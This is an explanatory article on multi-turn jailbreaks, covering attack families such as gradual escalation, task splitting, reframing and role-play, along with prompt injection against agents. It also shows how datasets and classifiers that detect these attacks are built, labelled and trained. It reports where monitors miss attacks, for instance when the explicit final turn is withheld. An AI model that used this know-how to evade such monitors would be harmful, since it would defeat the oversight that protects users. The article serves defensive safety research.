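- In task splitting, the user divides a harmful goal into parts that look harmless separately.
- In reframing, the user responds to a refusal by presenting the request differently.
- In role-play, the user places the request inside a fictional situation or gives the model a character.
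- In ambiguity, the user keeps the purpose vague enough for an innocent reading to remain possible.

These families leave different evidence. Gradual escalation is visible in the direction of the conversation, and reframing is visible in the earlier refusals. Task splitting may be visible only when the parts are combined, and even a whole conversation may not contain them all, because users can also split a task across sessions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) examines this case.

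Harm can also build up without an attacker. A lonely user's exchanges with a companion chatbot might become increasingly hopeless while both remain polite. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) argues that classifiers that depend on surface wording may miss this kind of harm because no message is openly toxic.

### The human conversations of 2024

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, an influential early dataset of multi-turn attacks, came from the data company Scale in August 2024. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, collected 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of 5.4 prompts each. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, count 2 to 34 turns per conversation and 406 distinct harmful goals in the dataset, so about a quarter of the conversations nearly repeat another conversation's goal.

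People succeeded in more than 70% of attempts on 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard set of test requests. Automated attacks that used a single prompt had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences.

That gap helped to convince researchers that single-prompt tests were too easy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because Li and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks by people with single-turn attacks by programs. A skilled person who thinks about each refusal would probably beat an automated attack even if both had to start a new conversation for every attempt. *M2S* (2025) notes that human multi-turn attacks need experts and a lot of time. Li and colleagues also included a stronger automated comparison, which counted a success if any of six attacks worked, but six automated attempts still involve much less human effort.

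The set is also less useful for training classifiers than its size suggests, because Li and colleagues removed the models' answers before release, along with sensitive and export-controlled material. A developer who wants to train a classifier on both sides of a conversation has to generate new answers, and a current model may refuse where the original one complied. The user's later prompts would then not fit the new answers.

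### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a more recent study from the networking company Cisco, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the results as percentages, with changes in percentage points.

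| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11 | +9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 25 | +22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 73 | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34 | 88 | +54 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24 | 43 | +19 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65 | 31 | −34 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64 | 29 | −35 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34 | 8 | −26 |

Eight of the 15 models changed by more than 15 points between the single-turn and multi-turn tests, five up and three down. A buyer who relied on the single-turn results would think GPT-5.4 was much safer than Nova 2 Lite, but Nova 2 Lite did better than every other model in the multi-turn tests. Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn success is a poor guide to multi-turn resistance, and their figures support that for the tests they ran.

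Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-turn attacks against the three Amazon models, which is hard to explain if longer conversations simply make models weaker. An attacker with five turns can always stop after the first, so if both tests had used the same requests and counted a success at any turn, the multi-turn rate could hardly have been lower. The drop suggests that the tests differed in more than length. One may have used harder requests, for example, or techniques that work better on some models than on others.

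Cisco's way of counting attempts makes the comparison harder still. The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks on average, so the rate doesn't give the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded. The report also doesn't describe matching requests or attempts between the two tests. Cisco deliberately included many prompts that had worked before, so neither rate estimates how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

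In Conley and Chang's results for the same five families of attack, the average success rate across the 15 models ranged only from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. The choice of model and whether reasoning was turned on both mattered much more than the kind of attack. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok.

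The study follows earlier work by Cisco on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In that work, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks. Cisco sells a product that protects AI systems, so it benefits commercially when buyers worry about the models.

Neither Cisco result measures safety classifiers, because Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters a finished product might have. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it. That is plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to show by how much.

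### More turns, or just more tries?

A longer conversation gives an attacker more chances, and this alone could raise the success rate. Models answer with some randomness, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports 35% success with single-turn attacks and 86% with five turns, and attributes the improvement to adapting over the conversation. With five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.65^5 = 88% of the time, slightly more often than the five-turn attack.

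Conversation may still have mattered. Some requests are much easier than others, and repeating a request that the model always refuses doesn't help. In the extreme case, 35% of requests would succeed every time and the rest never would, so five tries would still give 35%. Repeated single prompts could therefore have reached anything from 35% to 88%. The reported 86% lies within that range, and only an experiment could show how much of the gain came from context.

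How researchers count successes can make this worse. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that counting a success at any turn gives one multi-turn attack the same advantage as several single-turn attempts, so it scores only the final turn. This makes the comparison fair, but it misses harmful answers from earlier in the conversation, which an operator would still care about.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn methods with budgets of up to 50 interactions and then up to 10. With the smaller budget, the success rates of three methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points on four target models, while those of the other two fell by at most about 8 points and sometimes rose slightly. So some published success rates partly reflect how long the attacker could search, but some methods still work with a small budget. The experiment didn't test whether a conversation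 beats the same number of separate prompts.

Testing whether the earlier messages in a conversation help an attacker would require a budget-matched comparison. A single-turn attacker and a multi-turn attacker would pursue the same harmful goals with equal skill and send the model the same number of messages. The single-turn attacker could learn from refusals and rewrite the request, but would have to send each version in a new conversation. The same judge would apply the same standard for harm to both, and either attacker would succeed if any answer met it. If the multi-turn attacker still succeeded more often, the model's access to the earlier messages would be the likely cause.

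Results should also be reported separately for each technique. At three levels of *APort Vault* (2026), which tests AI agents that make payments, one category of attack went from 1 success in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. All the other categories combined went from 9 in about 36,000 to 18 in about 34,000. Nearly all the extra successes came from one category, but an overall ratio would suggest that conversation helped attackers in general.

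Given this objection, large gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates shouldn't count as proof that context weakens models. Context may explain some of the gap, but studies that don't match the number of attempts can't show how much.

### Fooling the model is different from escaping the classifier

A developer deciding whether to collect conversation-level labels needs to know whether a classifier detects more harm when given the whole conversation. Attack success rates don't measure this because they describe the guarded model.

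An attack can fool the model and still be easy to detect, because many escalating conversations end with an openly harmful request that a classifier can block even if it scores each message separately. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two small classifiers of this kind on 500 synthetic conversations that ended with an explicit harmful prompt. One caught 96% of them, mostly only at the last message, and the other caught all of them, usually by the second message. The perfect score is partly an artefact of the repetitive templates used in the test, according to the paper.

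Catching a conversation at the last message may be enough. If the earlier answers were harmless and the classifier blocks the explicit request before the model answers it, the user has gained nothing dangerous. Conversation-level data is more useful when the user never makes an explicit request, or when earlier answers have already helped with the harmful goal.

*PsychoPass* (2026) shows how much a content classifier can depend on explicit endings. When the researchers withheld the final turns, Meta's Llama Guard 4 fell to chance performance. The classifier is meant to detect harmful content, and the early turns may not contain any, so this is not really a malfunction. But it means such a classifier gives little warning before harmful content appears.

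The repeated-tries objection also matters less for detection. Even if multi-turn attacks succeed only because the attacker keeps trying, the failed tries are still in the conversation, and five versions of a refused request are evidence that the last message alone doesn't contain. This evidence is weak, because a nurse whose question about an overdose is wrongly refused will probably rephrase it too. The training data therefore needs conversations like hers labelled "harmless".

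Dataset builders also have to specify whether a conversation-level label refers to the attempt or to the result. According to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), some datasets apply the label to any attempt to obtain disallowed content, and others only to attempts that succeed. If the model refuses every disallowed request, the conversation would be labelled harmful in the first kind of dataset and safe in the second.

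### Does the history improve detection?

Pramod and colleagues tested this on AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. They took 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had split into 3 to 13 requests, along with 583 harmless counterparts, and had the model Gemma 4 write the agent's side of each conversation. They also used Gemma 4 to monitor the conversations, giving one version only the agent's current message and another the whole history. They set both versions to wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

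The team ran the same monitors on conversations with prompt injection. In these, a harmful instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the user may be innocent. The table shows the share of harmful conversations each monitor caught.

| What the monitor received and judged | Split tasks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 78% | 82% |
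| Whole history; the intent of all the tasks together | 96% | No usable threshold |
| Whole history; the agent's current action | 94% | 99.7% |

Giving the classifier the whole history reduced the share of missed conversations on split tasks from 22% to about 5%. This is good evidence that context helps, because the comparison uses the same conversations and the same limit on false positives. The limit has to apply to conversations rather than messages, because a classifier that uses the highest message score has more chances to wrongly flag a longer conversation. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 9.5% of harmless 20-message conversations.

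The monitor without history still caught 78% of the split tasks, so most weren't completely hidden. In many of these conversations, the agent took a clearly harmful step well before the request that completed the goal. A classifier that received only the user's messages, one at a time, might have done worse.

The results probably don't carry over directly to ordinary chat. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and a limit of 10% is far too loose for rare misuse.

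The failure on prompt injection is the most useful result for anyone designing labels. The harmless conversations in that test contained the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, but in the harmless ones the agent refused to follow them. A monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation flagged both kinds, and no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. The monitor that judged the agent's current action, given the same history, told the two kinds apart almost without error.

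Existing classifiers don't always make good use of longer text. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four classifiers on 2,653 harmful computer tasks, each divided into plausible steps. None flagged more than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step. When given all the steps joined together, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 27% and the three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. The largest Qwen version did no better than the smallest, and Feng and colleagues suspect that training data, rather than model size, limits performance.

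That explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't show how much combining the steps contributed. Later steps may have been more suspicious on their own, and Feng and colleagues didn't compare the joined text's score with the highest score from any single step. They also give no false-positive rate for harmless tasks of the same length, so some of the increase could come from classifiers flagging long technical texts more often.

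A developer can give an existing classifier the whole conversation and tell it to consider the context. *TRACE* (2026) does this with Llama Guard 3, instructing it to treat a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is heading towards harm. Trying this takes little effort and no new labels. But the classifier learned from individual messages, and the instruction doesn't supply the frequencies that distinguish Ruth's helpful neighbour from a fraudster. A developer would still need labelled conversations of both kinds to find out whether the instruction worked.

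## How are datasets of whole conversations built and labelled?

A conversation is harder to collect than a prompt because each message depends on the ones before it. It is also harder to label because it can be harmless at the start, ambiguous in the middle and harmful at the end.

### Written, logged and simulated conversations

| Source | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
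| Human testers | Scale's multi-turn jailbreaks | Inventive reactions to refusals | Small and expensive |
| Logs | WildChat | Real purposes and wording | Little serious harm, and unknown intent |
| Simulation | XGuard-Train | Size, and a goal the developer chose | Models imitating attackers |

Human testers react to refusals in ways that are hard to script. In a simulation, a language model plays the user. The developer gives it a goal, so the user's intent is known from the start, whereas annotators of logged conversations have to guess it.

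Simulated conversations are also easier to update. When the guarded model changes, a developer can rerun the simulated users to get messages that fit its new answers. But a simulated attacker will probably pursue its goal in every message, while a real one might spend half an hour on an unrelated topic, such as holiday plans, between attempts.

### Two large datasets of attacks

XGuard-Train, released in 2025, has 30,695 simulated jailbreak conversations in 13 risk categories. A system called X-Teaming generated them using several language models that worked together and adapted their attacks as each conversation went on. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length as about five turns, where one turn is a user's message and the model's answer.

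A developer who wants to train a classifier on XGuard-Train has to find harmless conversations elsewhere. The dataset's public page also displays no explicit licence, according to *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which used the dataset for non-commercial research only. A company would need to ask the dataset's creators for permission.

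The security company Zscaler built a larger dataset of 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks, and described it in June 2026 in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. The harmless half combines four public collections (WildChat, UltraChat, ShareGPT and OASST2) with hard negatives, which are harmless conversations structured like attacks. The paper mentions no public release or licence for the data.

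| Kind of attack | Conversations | Share of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request presented as research, fiction or similar | 24,392 | 50% |
| Short escalation that builds on earlier compliance | 9,839 | 20% |
| Gradual escalation from a harmless topic | 4,986 | 10% |
| Persistence after refusals | 4,657 | 10% |
| Task splitting | 2,095 | 4% |
| One harmful message late in a harmless conversation | 903 | 2% |
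| Final request to rework a harmless discussion into something harmful | 253 | 0.5% |
| Prompt injection and others | 1,214 | 3% |

The corpus is balanced between harmful and harmless conversations but not between kinds of attack. In a test set with these proportions, a classifier could miss every task-splitting attack and still catch 96% of the jailbreaks. Conversation-level data is also most useful against task splitting, so a developer should report results for those attacks separately.

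### Was there an attempt, or did it succeed?

Zscaler counts a conversation as a jailbreak if any answer contains harmful content that the user obtained through adversarial manipulation, and as safe otherwise. In AICompanionBench, a benchmark of conversations with the Replika chatbot, Ren and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if the chatbot starts a harmful topic, or if the user starts one and the chatbot follows, reinforces or escalates it.

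The table applies both rules as written and compares them with a label for the user's intent.

| What happens | Zscaler | AICompanionBench | User's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user manipulates the model into producing harmful content | Jailbreak | Unsafe | Harmful |
| The user tries this, but the model refuses | Safe | Safe | Harmful |
| The user asks openly for harmful content, and the model complies | Safe | Unsafe | Harmful |
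| The model produces harmful content that the user didn't want | Safe | Unsafe | Harmless |

Zscaler's rule is easier for annotators to apply, because they can read a harmful answer but have to infer intent. It suits an operator who wants to know when the guarded model has failed. It is much less useful for finding persistent attackers whose attempts all fail.

The rule also fits poorly with how Zscaler uses its classifier, which scores each conversation with the final answer removed. Suppose 100 conversations are identical up to the last user message, with nothing harmful in the earlier answers. The guarded model then complies in 30 and refuses in 70. The rule labels the 30 differently from the 70, but the classifier receives the same text for all 100. The most accurate score it could give is 0.3, which is below Zscaler's threshold of 0.5, so it would miss all 30 jailbreaks.

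This conflict may be rare in practice. The harmless half of the corpus consists of ordinary conversations and hard negatives, so it probably contains few refused attacks. If so, the classifier has mostly learned to distinguish attackers from ordinary users, even though the rule depends on what the model produced. It would then be likely to flag many refused attempts, which are false positives under the rule.

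Zscaler also doesn't seem to apply the rule consistently. In one kind of attack, the user ends a harmless discussion by asking the model to turn it into something harmful. As described, these conversations count as jailbreaks because of that request, before the model has answered. The paper also states that its labels follow each source dataset's definition, so the data may mix attempted jailbreaks with successful ones.

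A developer can record both the attempt and the result, in separate fields, instead of choosing between them. This adds one question per conversation and lets later users of the dataset derive whichever label they need.

### The turn at which harm begins

Annotators have to label each turn, or mark the turn at which harm begins (the onset), to show when an operator should have stepped in. A label for the whole conversation doesn't show this.

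Yan and colleagues did this automatically. Three classifiers (HarmBench's, GPT-4o and MD-Judge) checked every answer, and each answer's label was the share of classifiers that flagged it (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1). The onset was the first answer flagged by at least two classifiers. These graded labels can also indicate that answers are getting worse before most of the classifiers flag them as harmful.

The onset depends heavily on the number of votes required. Yan and colleagues repeated their test on XGuard-Train with three definitions of the onset and measured how early their own detector, SafeDream, and the older WildGuard flagged conversations.

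| Votes needed for "harmful" | SafeDream's average alarm | WildGuard's average alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1.53 turns late | 3.17 turns late |
| Two of three | 1.11 turns early | 0.53 turns late |
| All three | 1.54 turns early | 0.12 turns late |

The definition affects when harm is counted as beginning, but not when the detectors raise the alarm. Requiring one vote instead of two moved the average onset about 2.6 turns earlier, which is a lot in conversations of about five turns. Yan and colleagues note that SafeDream warned earlier than the other methods they compared under every definition. But whether it warns before any harm occurs depends on which definition is right.

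The classifiers also judged each answer without the earlier conversation. In the example of the fake bank text to Ruth, the last answer was only an official-sounding request to ring a number. None of the three classifiers would be likely to flag that text on its own, so the conversation would have no onset.

Human annotators could use the context, but once they know how a conversation ends, they may find its opening more suspicious than it was. To avoid this, a developer could show them one message at a time and ask after each whether they are concerned yet. This takes longer than labelling the whole conversation once, so it may be practical only for a sample of conversations.

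The onset of harm is also different from the onset of intent. A user's purpose may become clear two messages before the model says anything harmful, or only afterwards. An operator who wants to prevent harm needs labels for the onset of intent, while one who wants to measure the guarded model's failures needs labels for the onset of harm.

### Two conversations with the same opening

Suppose two users both ask how banks word their fraud alerts, whether people in their eighties answer texts, and whether an elderly neighbour's bank would text her. One then asks for a message that poses as the bank. The other asks how to warn the neighbour about scams. The first conversation is labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless".

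These final labels cause trouble if the developer wants a classifier that gives warnings during a conversation. Developers often train one by cutting each conversation into openings of increasing length. If every opening inherits its conversation's final label, this creates the shared-prefix problem, in which two conversations start with the same three messages but those messages are labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other.

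At least three kinds of attack in Zscaler's corpus begin with harmless messages: gradual escalation, a single late harmful message, and a final request to rework the discussion. These three make up 6,142 conversations, about 13% of the jailbreaks. If a conversation has 20 harmless messages followed by a harmful one, giving its label to each of the 20 shorter openings would mislabel them all. Zscaler trained on whole conversations, so its training data doesn't contain these errors. But the paper also describes scoring unfinished conversations as an option, and the classifier's inputs would then differ from the whole conversations it was trained on.

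Inherited labels can train a classifier to forecast whether a conversation will turn harmful, but the forecasts are correct only if the training data has the same mix of harmful and harmless conversations as live traffic. If half of the training conversations with a certain opening turn harmful, their conflicting labels teach the classifier that the opening carries a 50% risk. If only one in 10,000 people who write that opening in live traffic have a harmful purpose, the classifier would overestimate the risk by a factor of 5,000.

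A safer approach is to label each opening by its own content. The developer needs to know the onset to do this, and can then treat openings that end before it as harmless or uncertain. Changes to the training method can also limit the damage from inherited labels.

Some datasets already contain related pairs, such as HarmfulQA's safe and unsafe conversations for the same question. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, kept only the first answer from each conversation, because their method needed one harmful answer and one correction. They then labelled the answers with a separate guardrail model, which was important because the first answer in an unsafe conversation may be harmless. But discarding the later turns loses the information about how the two conversations diverged.

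### Learning the source instead of the harm

If all the harmful conversations come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, a classifier can get every label right by recognising the source. It might rely on punctuation, length or a recurring phrase. Such a pattern is called a shortcut, and it stops working when a real attacker writes in a different style.

Hughes and colleagues trained multi-turn classifiers on data with this weakness. All 4,000 unsafe conversations came from XGuard-Train and all 4,000 safe ones from WildChat, so the source alone determines the label. The two examples they published differ in style as well as purpose. The unsafe one opens with a polite greeting and a description of the user's job, while the safe one is a hurried request for a video script.

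The paper reports no test for shortcuts. It gives only a combined average length for the two sources, 2,809 tokens, so readers can't check whether length alone would reveal the label.

The classifiers' behaviour is consistent with an easy shortcut, which is to label a text by recognising its source. Hughes and colleagues studied membership inference, in which an outsider tries to find out whether a classifier was trained on a particular text. Against three fully fine-tuned Llama classifiers, their standard attack scored about 0.86 to 0.87 when both labels came from BeaverTails, but only 0.51 to 0.52 on the XGuard-Train and WildChat data. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A classifier that easily recognises the source would be equally confident about texts it had and hadn't been trained on, so the attack would struggle to tell them apart. The two datasets also differ in other ways,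 so this is only weak evidence.

The problem doesn't invalidate the privacy study, because it compares training texts with similar texts from the same sources. But the data can't show that the classifiers recognise harm in conversations.

Zscaler reduces the risk by adding hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that resemble attacks. Its test benchmark of 14,038 conversations includes 278 harmless ones with more than 20 messages, so that the classifier can't simply treat length as a sign of an attack. It also includes 390 short harmless conversations with polite follow-ups and 190 harmless discussions of security testing.

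Even so, 81% of the harmless test conversations come from four public collections that supply none of the jailbreaks, so a classifier could get most of the harmless ones right by recognising those collections. Zscaler's classifier can't have relied on this alone. It wrongly flagged about 230 harmless conversations, and even if all of them were among the 1,246 hard negatives that Zscaler generated, it still got about 81% of that group right. But similar hard negatives appear in the training data, so it may have learned to recognise their style too.

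Conversation length still reveals some labels. Every harmless conversation in the benchmark has at least four messages, so any shorter one must be a jailbreak. This affects at most 318 conversations, and adding short harmless ones would be an easy fix.

A developer can look for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on only the number of messages and words in each conversation. If it predicts the labels well, the dataset needs rebalancing. The developer can also give a classifier only the conversation openings that annotators consider harmless. If it can still identify which conversations are attacks, it is probably using style or source.

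### Topic-matched conversations

Yan and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts by giving each attack a harmless counterpart. They identified the topic from the attack's first user message, then asked GPT-4o to write a harmless conversation on that topic with a similar number of turns. Their three labelling classifiers checked every turn, and GPT-4o rewrote any conversation that a classifier flagged. They did this for XGuard-Train and two smaller sets of attacks, SafeDialBench and SafeMTData.

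A classifier trained on these pairs can't succeed by treating every conversation about, say, medication as harmful. Matching the number of turns also removes most of the clue from length. Yan and colleagues claim that the only remaining difference is how the conversation develops, but this goes too far for several reasons:

- GPT-4o wrote both sides of the harmless conversations, while X-Teaming generated the attacks, so each label still has its own style.
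- An attack may open on a harmless topic and then move to another. Its counterpart stays on the first topic, so the later messages still differ in subject.
- Rejecting every conversation with a flagged turn removes difficult harmless examples, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses. The false-positive rate on such clean data will probably be lower than on real conversations.

Yan and colleagues' model distinguished attacks from harmless conversations with an area under the ROC curve of 0.908, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When they shuffled the turns, the score dropped to 0.633. A model that processed each turn independently scored only 0.517. If individual turns had revealed which system wrote them, that model should have done much better.

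However, these models received 69 numbers for each turn instead of its text. The team derived these numbers from a language model's internal activations and designed them to capture safety information. This conversion may have removed much of the writing style, which a classifier that reads the text could still use. Shuffling may also have changed more than the order. The independent-turn model dropped to 0.410 even though order shouldn't matter to it, perhaps because the shuffled conversations no longer made sense.

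Branching would give a closer match. The developer would keep an attack up to the message before it turns harmful, then have the same simulator write a harmless continuation and the same guarded model answer it. Both versions would share the opening, the topic and the writers, and would form the shared-prefix pairs that an early-warning classifier needs. The harmless endings might seem forced after an opening written for an attack, so someone should read a sample.

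### Splits and cut-offs

Randomly splitting conversations into training and test data makes the test too easy, because a simulator can produce many versions of one plan, and these can end up in both sets. The Zscaler team removed any test conversation that matched a training conversation in full, in its first or last user message, or in two or more messages at the start or end. These rules catch many reused templates, but not paraphrases of the same plan.

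The training and evaluation sets also contain largely the same kinds of attack, and both take harmless conversations from UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2. The paper calls its evaluation "out-of-distribution", but testing on unfamiliar attacks would require leaving at least one whole kind out of training. For example, the developer could train the classifier without split-task attacks and then measure how many of those attacks it catches. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that SafeDream may need retraining for new kinds of attack.

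Conversations by the same author should also stay on one side of the split. The Replika excerpts that Ren and colleagues collected came from 7,074 Reddit users, who posted an average of about six each. If one user's excerpts were in both sets, a classifier could score higher by recognising a character or running joke from training. In simulated data, the model that wrote the messages takes the place of the author, so a developer should test on conversations written by a different model.

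Long conversations create a separate labelling problem. Zscaler's classifier receives at most 256 tokens of each message and only the latest 24 messages. The average message in its benchmark is about 211 tokens long, so many probably exceed the limit. If the harmful part of an answer comes after the cut, the label is still "jailbreak" but the classifier doesn't receive the evidence for it. Some training attacks have 34 messages, so the first ten are lost. This may do little damage if those messages are a harmless introduction, but if they explain a later request, the label could be impossible to learn.

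Hughes and colleagues allow 8,192 tokens per conversation, but their longest conversation has 20,709. Whatever the limit, a developer should check a sample of labels against the shortened text that the classifier receives.

### Harm that builds slowly

A companion chatbot might tell a lonely user that it missed him while he was with his friends. One such remark sounds affectionate, but if the chatbot says this every weekend for three months, he may stop going out. An annotator would need most of that history to recognise the harm.

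AICompanionBench contains real conversations, but only short excerpts of them. Ren and colleagues extracted the text from screenshots posted on Reddit between January 2021 and January 2026. The average excerpt has seven messages and 378 characters, and some have only one message. This may partly explain why all 20 models they tested had trouble recognising manipulation. A single affectionate remark could be manipulative or sincere, and the screenshot often leaves out the evidence needed to tell.

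The source also affects the content, because people tend to post conversations that are funny, shocking or upsetting, and a gradual change over months doesn't fit in a screenshot. The labelling instructions put sexual conversations that the user enjoys in the same category as unwanted advances, so a classifier trained on these labels couldn't learn to tell consent from harassment. That category makes up nearly half of the benchmark.

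To cover harms that develop slowly, a developer would need months of conversations from people who had agreed to share them. Annotators could compare one week with an earlier one and label the change, such as whether the chatbot discourages outside friendships more often. The harmless histories should include users who talk to the chatbot as often as those in the harmful histories, or the classifier may learn to flag heavy use.

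### Several conversations by one person

When a user splits a task across sessions or becomes more distressed over time, the unit to label is the user's history over some period.

Hughes and colleagues built data of this kind for a classifier meant to identify vulnerable users. They grouped WildChat conversations by user and put them in chronological order to form the safe class. For the unsafe class, they grouped emotional-support dialogues from ESConv, a crowdsourced collection, and joined each patient's therapy session transcripts. They made sure no WildChat conversation appeared in both this dataset and their multi-turn one.

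This has the same weakness as their other pairing, probably in a stronger form. The unsafe examples are all conversations with a supporter or therapist, while the safe ones are requests to a general chatbot. A classifier could learn to recognise the format of a support session without learning anything about how distress develops. The grouped histories are also fairly short, averaging 1,587 tokens compared with 2,809 for the team's single conversations.

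A better dataset would draw both classes from the same service. It would include vulnerable users who mostly ask about homework or recipes, and stable users who sometimes talk about a bad day. Without those stable users, any mention of sadness would identify the unsafe class.

To build examples of split tasks, a developer could divide a labelled conversation into sessions on different days and place ordinary conversations between them. The harmless counterpart would contain similar questions from one user with an innocent reason for asking them all. Questions from several unrelated users wouldn't be enough, because the classifier has to learn when one person's combination of questions is suspicious and when it reflects a hobby or a job.

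## How is a classifier trained on these labels?

During training, an algorithm compares the classifier's score for each example with the label and calculates the loss, a number that measures the error. It then adjusts the classifier's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset. The formula for the loss determines what the classifier learns from a given label.

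### The loss on one example

The usual formula is binary cross-entropy. The label y is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, and p is the classifier's estimate of the probability of harm:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Suppose the text is a request for a fake message from Ruth's bank. Its label is "harmful", so the loss is −ln(p). The table compares this loss with the loss under the opposite label.

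| Classifier's estimate (p) | Loss if the label is "harmful" | Loss if the label is "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The loss is largest when the classifier makes a confident prediction that contradicts the label. This makes wrong labels damaging, because a classifier that is confidently right about a mislabelled text gets a large loss, and training pushes it towards the wrong label.

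The classifier produces a logit, z, which can be any number. The sigmoid function converts it to a probability: p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). A logit of 0 means 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −4 means about 2%. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y. For a harmful text (y = 1) with p = 0.1, the slope is −0.9, so training raises the logit. At p = 0.9, the slope is −0.1, so training raises the logit a ninth as strongly.

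A developer can also discourage unjustified confidence by using soft labels, which are fractions instead of 0 or 1. If seven of ten annotators call a text harmful, its label could be 0.7. The loss is then lowest when the classifier predicts p = 0.7, and it rises from 0.61 to 1.39 if the prediction increases to 0.99.

Another classifier can supply the soft labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their linear probe on scores from a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4. The probe performed similarly when trained on hard labels, the 0s and 1s from their synthetic data pipeline. A developer without a large classifier could probably use hard labels for this kind of data with little loss in performance. Soft labels could matter more for harassment or hate, where annotators often disagree, but this experiment covered only CBRN weapons.

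### A language model that emits a label

Language models already predict the next word, so a developer can frame classification as the same task. For their input classifier, Sharma and colleagues put the user's text inside a template that explains what counts as harmful. The template ends partway through a sentence about the text, and the next word is either "harmful" or "not". Training raises the probability of the correct word, and the operator can use the probability of "harmful" as the score.

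The alternative to predicting the next word is a value head, a small added layer that converts the model's internal activations into a logit. Sharma and colleagues trained input and output classifiers both ways. Predicting the next word worked better for both, especially input classifiers. They suggest that it makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining, avoids adding new parameters that could overfit, and describes the task in the template. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

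The starting model also affects how well the classifier performs. With the same data and settings, classifiers built from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had only been through pretraining, did better than those built from versions trained as assistants. An assistant may already treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while a classifier for chemical weapons has to learn a narrower rule. A developer who starts from an assistant may therefore need some of the labelled data just to undo its earlier training.

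Prompting a model was less effective than training one. Sharma and colleagues gave the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 32 labelled examples in its prompt, but it stopped fewer attacks than the trained Haiku classifiers.

### A classifier that scores every token

An output classifier has to act before the answer is complete. Sharma and colleagues used a value head for this classifier, despite its lower accuracy, because it can easily produce a score after every token. Each score estimates, from the part generated so far, whether the full answer will be harmful. Streaming stops when a score exceeds the threshold.

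For an answer of T tokens, the training loss is:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over t = 1 to T of cross-entropy(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the estimate after token t, and y is the label for the whole answer. The first term continues to train the model to predict text, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ is that term's weight.

The simplest choice is to let each p_t be the classifier's own score at that token. But a streaming classifier can't take back a decision to stop, so one high score affects everything after it. Sharma and colleagues account for this by gradually replacing each score with the highest score so far:

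p_t = (1 − ω) × (score at t) + ω × (highest score up to t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Starting with the highest score alone could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive a correction.

Suppose the scores for a three-token answer are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. At the end of training, the formula uses 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. If the answer is harmless, the total loss rises from 1.53 to 2.51, which penalises the spike to 0.7 because it would have cut off a good answer. If the answer is harmful, the loss falls from 4.27 to 3.02, because the later drop to 0.2 no longer matters once the classifier has stopped the answer.

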